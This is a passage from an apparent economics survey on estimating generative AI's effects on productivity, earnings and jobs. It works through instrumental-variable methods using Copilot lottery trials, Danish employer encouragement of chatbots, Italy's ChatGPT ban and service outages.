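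*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) extends the measure of AI staff to generative AI and to agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It finds that AI investment is associated with productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) puts the difference at about one percentage point a year. The gains come from AI jobs that build organization capital, which is lasting, firm-specific knowledge of how to produce more efficiently.

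| Study | Measure of AI | Source of the estimate | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues, plants | Survey of AI use, 2021 | No reported lack of expertise as instrument | −44% per standard deviation |
| McElheran and colleagues, firms | Survey of AI use, 2017 | Changes within firms, 2012–2017 | −2% per standard deviation |
| Babina and colleagues, 2024 | Share of AI staff | Ordinary regression and university ties | None detected, 2010–2018 |
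| Acharya and colleagues | Installed AI products | Timing of installation | +8.87% relative to non-adopters |
| Babina and colleagues, 2026 | AI-skilled employment | Association | About +1 point a year, recent years only |

Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that different datasets can lead to different conclusions because some record the use of AI and others its invention, and some record work done inside the firm rather than bought from suppliers. That could explain part of the gap between the zero effect of AI staff and the 8.87% effect of installed products, both estimated for listed American firms over much of the same decade.

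The timing of the recent gains is some evidence that AI caused them. If firms that invest in AI were just better run, their productivity should have grown faster in the earlier decade too. But both the firms that hire AI staff and their other advantages may have changed since then. The organization capital result has a similar weakness, because a well-run firm would probably build up such capital faster even without AI.

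## Trials, employer encouragement and service bans

The instruments in the firm-level studies arose by accident, so a critic can always suggest another route from the instrument to productivity. A company that hands out an AI tool by lottery removes part of this doubt, because winners and losers differ beforehand only by chance. But some winners ignore the tool and some losers get it anyway, so researchers treat winning as an instrument for use. The ratio estimate describes compliers, the workers who used the tool because they won. Researchers still have to defend the exclusion restriction, which requires that winning affect productivity only through use of the tool.

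### Three trials of a coding assistant

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed three company trials of GitHub Copilot. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code and was far weaker than today's coding agents. The main outcome is the number of pull requests a developer completes each week. A pull request is finished code that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

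| Company | Developers | Lottery | Support for winners | Effect of use on pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Half got access in September 2022, the rest in April 2023 | Emails | 27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | 320 | 61% got access in July 2023, the rest in December | Emails, training, encouragement from managers | 17.9% (18.7) |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Everybody got access in autumn 2023, in random order | None | 54.0% (42.6) |
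| Combined | | | | 26.1% (10.3) |

The combined estimate weights each trial by its precision, which gives Microsoft's trial about 64% of the weight. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered access signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails in February 2023. Microsoft then gave the control group access in April, earlier than planned, because they had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for them. The gap in use was therefore large for only a few weeks.

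To make the most of those weeks, Cui and colleagues weight each week by the gap in use between winners and losers. They also report a simpler comparison without the weighting, ending before the losers got access. There, winning raised pull requests by 4.7% across Microsoft and Accenture, with a standard error of 3.6, so the evidence for a gain depends on the weighting.

Cui and colleagues also estimated the gains by comparing users and non-users over time, without using the lottery. At Microsoft this gives a gain of 7.6%, against 27.4% with the lottery. At Accenture it gives 52.7%, against 17.9%. Chance could explain part of these gaps, and the lottery estimates describe only compliers. Still, the comparison without the lottery seems to have been too low at Microsoft and too high at Accenture, so a researcher without a lottery could not have corrected for the bias by assuming its direction.

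Accenture also ran a fourth trial, which it abandoned after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Nobody recorded which participants used Copilot. Under a cautious assumption about use, the estimate is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Adding this trial lowers the combined estimated gain from 26% to 21%.

### Office software and an online test

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product that adds AI to email, video meetings and documents. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 firms gave licenses to a random half of 7,137 workers. Microsoft's software recorded how the workers spent their time but not what they produced.

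Before the trial, the workers averaged 11.7 hours a week on email. Winning a license reduced this by 1.3 hours. Time in meetings and the number of documents completed did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own but need their coworkers' agreement to shorten meetings.

Their headline figure is larger, at 3.6 hours a week, because it describes workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They divide the 1.3 hours by the difference in the share of these regular users, about 36 percentage points. This assumes that only regular users saved time, but over 90% of the winners used Copilot at least once, and exclusion fails if occasional users saved any time at all. If half of the winners were occasional users who each saved half an hour a week, they would account for 0.25 of the 1.3 hours, and the saving for regular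 users would be about 2.9 hours. If we instead count everyone who tried Copilot as a user, the average saving is roughly 1.4 hours.

Part of the saving may also come from how the software measures email time, which it infers from when people open emails. Winners opened about seven fewer emails a week, probably because Copilot summarized some of them. The software may not count time spent reading those summaries as email time.

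Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, measured performance directly, though outside the workplace. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution, and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more, which closed about three quarters of the gap between them.

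Exclusion is more plausible here because participants had no managers, training sessions or colleagues through which winning could have affected their scores. But the task took about 20 minutes, and no employer had to decide what to do with the time saved.

### Training, morale and help from colleagues

Workplace trials often give people more than a license. At Accenture, developers who won a license could also attend a training session on Copilot, and the company asked managers to encourage its use. Most of the benefit of the training should come through Copilot. The encouragement from managers is a bigger concern, because a manager who starts paying attention to how a team works may raise the output of developers who never open the tool.

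One Accenture result is large enough to raise this suspicion. Winning increased how often developers compiled their code by 56%, although only 62% of the winners had adopted Copilot by the end of the trial. If the whole increase came through Copilot, its users compiled 112% more often. Cui and colleagues suggest that users may compile more often to check Copilot's suggestions. That is plausible, since the share of successful compilations fell, but extra attention from managers could also have contributed.

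A small direct effect of winning distorts the estimate most where the gap in use between winners and losers is narrowest. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, that gap averaged about 17.6 percentage points. If winning also raised output by 1% because developers felt valued, the estimated effect of Copilot would rise by 1 ÷ 0.176 = 5.7 points. At Accenture, where the gap averaged about 50 points, it would rise by 2 points. Cui and colleagues give more weight to weeks with a large gap, which reduces both this error and the noise.

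Being denied access can also affect how people work. Microsoft told the control group nothing about the trial, which should have limited disappointment at first. By spring 2023, however, some of them were asking for access, and the weeks just before they got it have the most weight in the estimate. If frustration lowered their output, the estimate is too high.

Effects between colleagues can bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who weren't offered the tool become more productive if they learn tricks from those who were, which makes the tool look less useful. But if developers with the tool submit more code, those without it may have to spend more time reviewing that code and write less of their own, which makes the tool look more useful. Microsoft assigned 1,130 of its developers by team, which should keep much of these effects within teams. But a developer who is offered Copilot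 and never opens it can then benefit from teammates who do, and the ratio estimate attributes that benefit to the users.

Dillon and colleagues checked for some of these problems. Winners attended about three more large meetings over six months, mostly in the first month. These were probably training sessions, and they are too few to explain much of the change in email time. The saving was similar for workers with many licensed close colleagues (1.4 hours) and those with few (1.2 hours). But even in the first group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had licenses, so the trial cannot show what happens when a whole team has the tool.

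Firms also varied in how they trained workers and encouraged use, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same trial. Winners' time in meetings fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many others. The average effect therefore reflects the license combined with different kinds of training and encouragement, not the license alone.

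### Employer encouragement in Denmark

None of these trials measured earnings or employment. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) did, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, but without random assignment. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to government records of monthly earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including software development, accounting, office work and teaching.

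About 43% of the workers surveyed said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. Of these, 83% had used one at work, compared with 47% of the others. Among otherwise similar workers, encouragement raised use by 36.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6 points, so it is a very strong instrument. But after ChatGPT's release, encouraged workers' earnings did not change relative to those of other workers in any of the 11 occupations.

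*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the March 2026 revision, extends the records, which had ended in June 2024, to December 2024. It keeps the encouragement comparison only as a robustness check in an appendix, where it still shows no effect on earnings or hours. The main evidence compares chatbot users with non-users before and after November 2022 and rules out earnings effects above 2%, whereas the 2025 version ruled out effects above 1%.

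The comparison over time matters because users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, and the whole gap existed before ChatGPT.

The 2% limit does not apply to estimates based on encouragement, which have to be divided by 0.363. Changes in earnings among similar workers had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With 25,000 workers, 43% of whom were encouraged, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups is roughly ±0.75 percentage points if workers are independent. Dividing by 0.363 gives about ±2.1 points for the effect of chatbot use. If shocks shared by colleagues doubled the interval, it would be about ±4.1 points.

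Encouragement also helps in judging the one effect that Humlum and Vestergaard found in the government records, which is that by December 2024 chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use had not moved more often than other users, and staff who had worked at encouraging workplaces since before ChatGPT had not moved more often than staff elsewhere. If chatbots helped people to move, a policy that raised use by 36 points should have led to more moves. More likely, people who have just changed occupation find chatbots especially useful, a possibility that Humlum and Vestergaard also raise.

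### Could encouragement hide a pay rise?

Employers choose whether to encourage chatbots, so encouragement could have a direct effect on earnings. If using a chatbot raised earnings by 5%, encouraged workers should have gained 0.363 × 5 = 1.8% relative to others. The observed difference was about zero, so encouragement would need a direct effect of about −1.8% to offset this gain.

Encouragement could lower pay in a few ways. An employer might hold down raises to pay for licenses and training, but 1.8% of an annual salary of 500,000 kroner is 9,000 kroner, which is probably more than a license costs. Employers in trouble might also encourage chatbot use to save money while freezing pay, but Humlum and Vestergaard find that encouragement is more common at more productive firms. Workers might accept lower raises because chatbots make their jobs more pleasant, but that would be an effect of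 using chatbots, not a direct effect of encouragement.

A positive direct effect seems more likely, because productive firms can afford larger raises. Coyle and colleagues found that better-managed British firms were more likely to adopt AI, but the Danish data contain no management score. If employers that encouraged chatbot use would have raised pay by 1.8% more than others anyway, the same zero estimate would be consistent with a 5% pay loss from chatbots.

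The main evidence against a direct effect in either direction is that the earnings of workers with and without employer initiatives followed similar paths before ChatGPT. Long-standing differences between employers are therefore unlikely to cause bias, but changes that began at the same time as the encouragement still could. For example, a new manager might have introduced both chatbots and a new pay system.

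Encouragement also reaches people whose chatbot use it doesn't change. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, uses simple examples to show that exclusion is often likely to fail among such people. Of every 100 encouraged workers in Denmark, about 47 would have used a chatbot anyway, 36 used one because of the encouragement, and 17 did not use one. The ratio estimate assumes that encouragement had no effect on the outcomes of the 47 or the 17.

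That assumption is doubtful. In the 2025 version, chatbot users whose employers encouraged use reported 10–40% larger benefits, such as time savings and better work. Some of the 47 may therefore have learned to use chatbots better. If this raised the average earnings of the 47 by 1%, it would add 0.47 points to the difference between encouraged and other workers, and 1.3 points to the estimated effect of using a chatbot. The 17 could be affected too. About 4% of non-users reported new work because of chatbots, such as teachers who had to check whether pupils had used one for homework.

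A 5% gain could be hidden, however, only if the 64 workers whose use did not change lost about 2.8% each because of the encouragement. Non-users provide a partial test. Those at encouraging workplaces fared about as well as those elsewhere, so there is no sign of such a loss. The comparison includes only about 1,800 non-users with encouragement, so by our rough calculation its interval extends about 1.5 points to each side, which is narrow enough to detect a 2.8% loss. But the two groups are not quite comparable, because people who ignore encouragement probably differ from people who have never received any.

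Workers' own answers also make a hidden 5% gain unlikely. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, so a 5% gain would mean that their pay rose by more than the time they saved. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked directly, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. The 2025 version estimates from workers' answers that only 3–7% of their time savings turned into higher pay. That would be at most about 0.2% of earnings, too little for either comparison to detect.

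### How much job loss the null results leave open

Null results on employment are harder to interpret, because AI has so far saved only a small share of working time. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out changes of more than 2% in total hours at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Encouragement raised use by 36.3 percentage points, and the average user saved about 2.8% of their hours. It therefore freed only about 0.363 × 2.8 = 1% of working time, so their result is consistent with employers cutting staff hours by the full amount saved.

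Humlum and Vestergaard's result for young workers is more precise. As in the United States, the share of jobs held by young workers fell in several exposed Danish occupations, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, they calculate that encouragement could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the decline, which was about 0.6 points from a base of about 8%.

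This calculation assumes that chatbots had no effect on hiring at the other workplaces, where nearly half of the workers also used them. If the effect is proportional to use, the limit is much higher. A difference of 36.3 points in use could have lowered the young workers' share by up to 0.33 points. About 64% of all the workers had used a chatbot, so the effect could be as large as 0.33 × 0.64 ÷ 0.363 = 0.58 points, nearly the whole decline.

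The smaller limit is probably closer to the truth, because an employer with no plans for chatbots has little reason to hire fewer beginners just because some staff use them. But an employer may stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, whether or not it encourages chatbots now. Comparing workplaces by encouragement would miss this effect.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask a similar question about studies that compare occupations by AI exposure. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1–6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and saved 1.4–2.2% of their total hours, or roughly 0.36 hours for each hour of use. If employers cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, an occupation whose workers used AI for 10% of their hours would lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

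Meng and Chen used the Current Population Survey to re-estimate two published comparisons that had found no clear decline. The table shows the largest loss consistent with each comparison for an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI.

| Comparison | Loss if employers cut all the time saved | Largest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab at Yale | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the Stanford payroll study | 3.5% | 4.5% |

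Both comparisons are therefore as consistent with employers having turned every hour saved into job cuts as with no job cuts at all.

The calculation assumes that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. If use were at least 10% more concentrated in exposed occupations than assumed, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out the possibility that all the saved time was converted into job cuts. Meng and Chen checked the assumption against data on 22 broad occupation groups and found that AI hours rose much less steeply with exposure than they had assumed. A weaker link makes the null results even less informative, although averages for broad groups cannot show how AI hours vary between individual occupations.

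The Danish data on young workers do better by this standard. Encouragement freed about 1% of working time, and Meng and Chen calculate a ratio of job losses to time saved of 0.34–0.36 if only young workers lost jobs. Job losses above about a third of the time saved would therefore have shown up, assuming that people who started using chatbots because of the encouragement saved as much time as the average user.

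The Danish records end in December 2024 and cover chatbots, not agents that can complete whole tasks. If AI saved 10% of working time instead of 1–2%, an equally precise comparison could distinguish job cuts that matched all the time saved from no job cuts. The earlier null results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of more capable AI, but later ones could be more informative.

### Italy's ban and service outages

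Researchers can also study what happens when people lose access to AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over its use of personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. Individual workers and firms did not choose the ban, so it was unrelated to how productive they were.

Cruces and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kreitmeir and Raschky that used the ban to study activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. They list it among the studies in which AI helps experienced people more. In the Microsoft trial, by contrast, Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 39% among developers who had recently joined the company and 13% among the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

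Both results could be right because they apply to different compliers. The Microsoft trial measures the gain for developers who started using Copilot after an email from their employer. The ban affected people who had chosen to use ChatGPT within four months of its release, and experienced programmers among them may already have known which tasks to give it.

GitHub records do not show who used ChatGPT, so they give only a reduced form. The first stage depends on what people used instead. During the ban, Italian programmers could still buy GitHub Copilot, on sale since June 2022, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network.

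Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT, that it made them 10% more productive, and that half of them found an equally good substitute. Suppose also that searching for the substitute reduced the output of those who switched by 3% over the four weeks. Average output would then fall by 0.20 × 10 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.6%. A researcher who assumed that all the users had lost access would divide by 0.40 and get an effect of 6.5%, which is too low. Dividing by the true fall in AI use, 0.20, would give 13%, which is too high because the ban also lowered output directly, through the time spent finding a substitute.

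Outages at AI providers raise the same issues, but they happen repeatedly, so each could serve as a separate instrument. Estimators that assume most instruments, or the largest group of them, are valid would be a poor choice, because outages tend to share flaws. Every outage interrupts people in the middle of a task, which slows them down even if the tool is of little use. Many may also happen when demand is high, and so coincide with busy working hours.

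MR-Egger suits this problem better. Suppose each hour of AI use adds 0.2 finished tasks and any interruption reduces the total by 0.1, however long it lasts.

| Outage | AI use lost per worker | Tasks lost per worker | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 hour | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 2 hours | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Long | 4 hours | 0.9 | 0.225 |

All three ratio estimates and their median are too high. But the points lie on a line with a slope of 0.2, the true effect, and an intercept of 0.1, the loss from the interruption itself. InSIDE is more believable here than for government programs, because the length of an outage has little to do with the loss from being interrupted. It would fail if people switched to another provider during long outages, since the time spent switching would then rise with the length of the outage.

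With several providers, researchers could also build a shift-share instrument by multiplying each provider's outages by a firm's earlier reliance on that provider. The timing of outages is probably close to random for any one firm, as Borusyak and colleagues require. Researchers would have to leave out failures at cloud companies that also took down email or payment systems, because those reduce output for reasons unrelated to AI.

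Even a perfect study of outages would measure only how much people depend on AI in the short run. Workers can postpone a task until the service returns, so output may fall one day and recover the next. People who have used AI for months may also have lost some of the skills they need to work without it. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away for follow-up questions, people who had used it did no worse than those who never had it, but they had used it for only one short task. Researchers also cannot learn much about jobs from outages, because employers do not hire or dismiss people because of a few hours' disruption.
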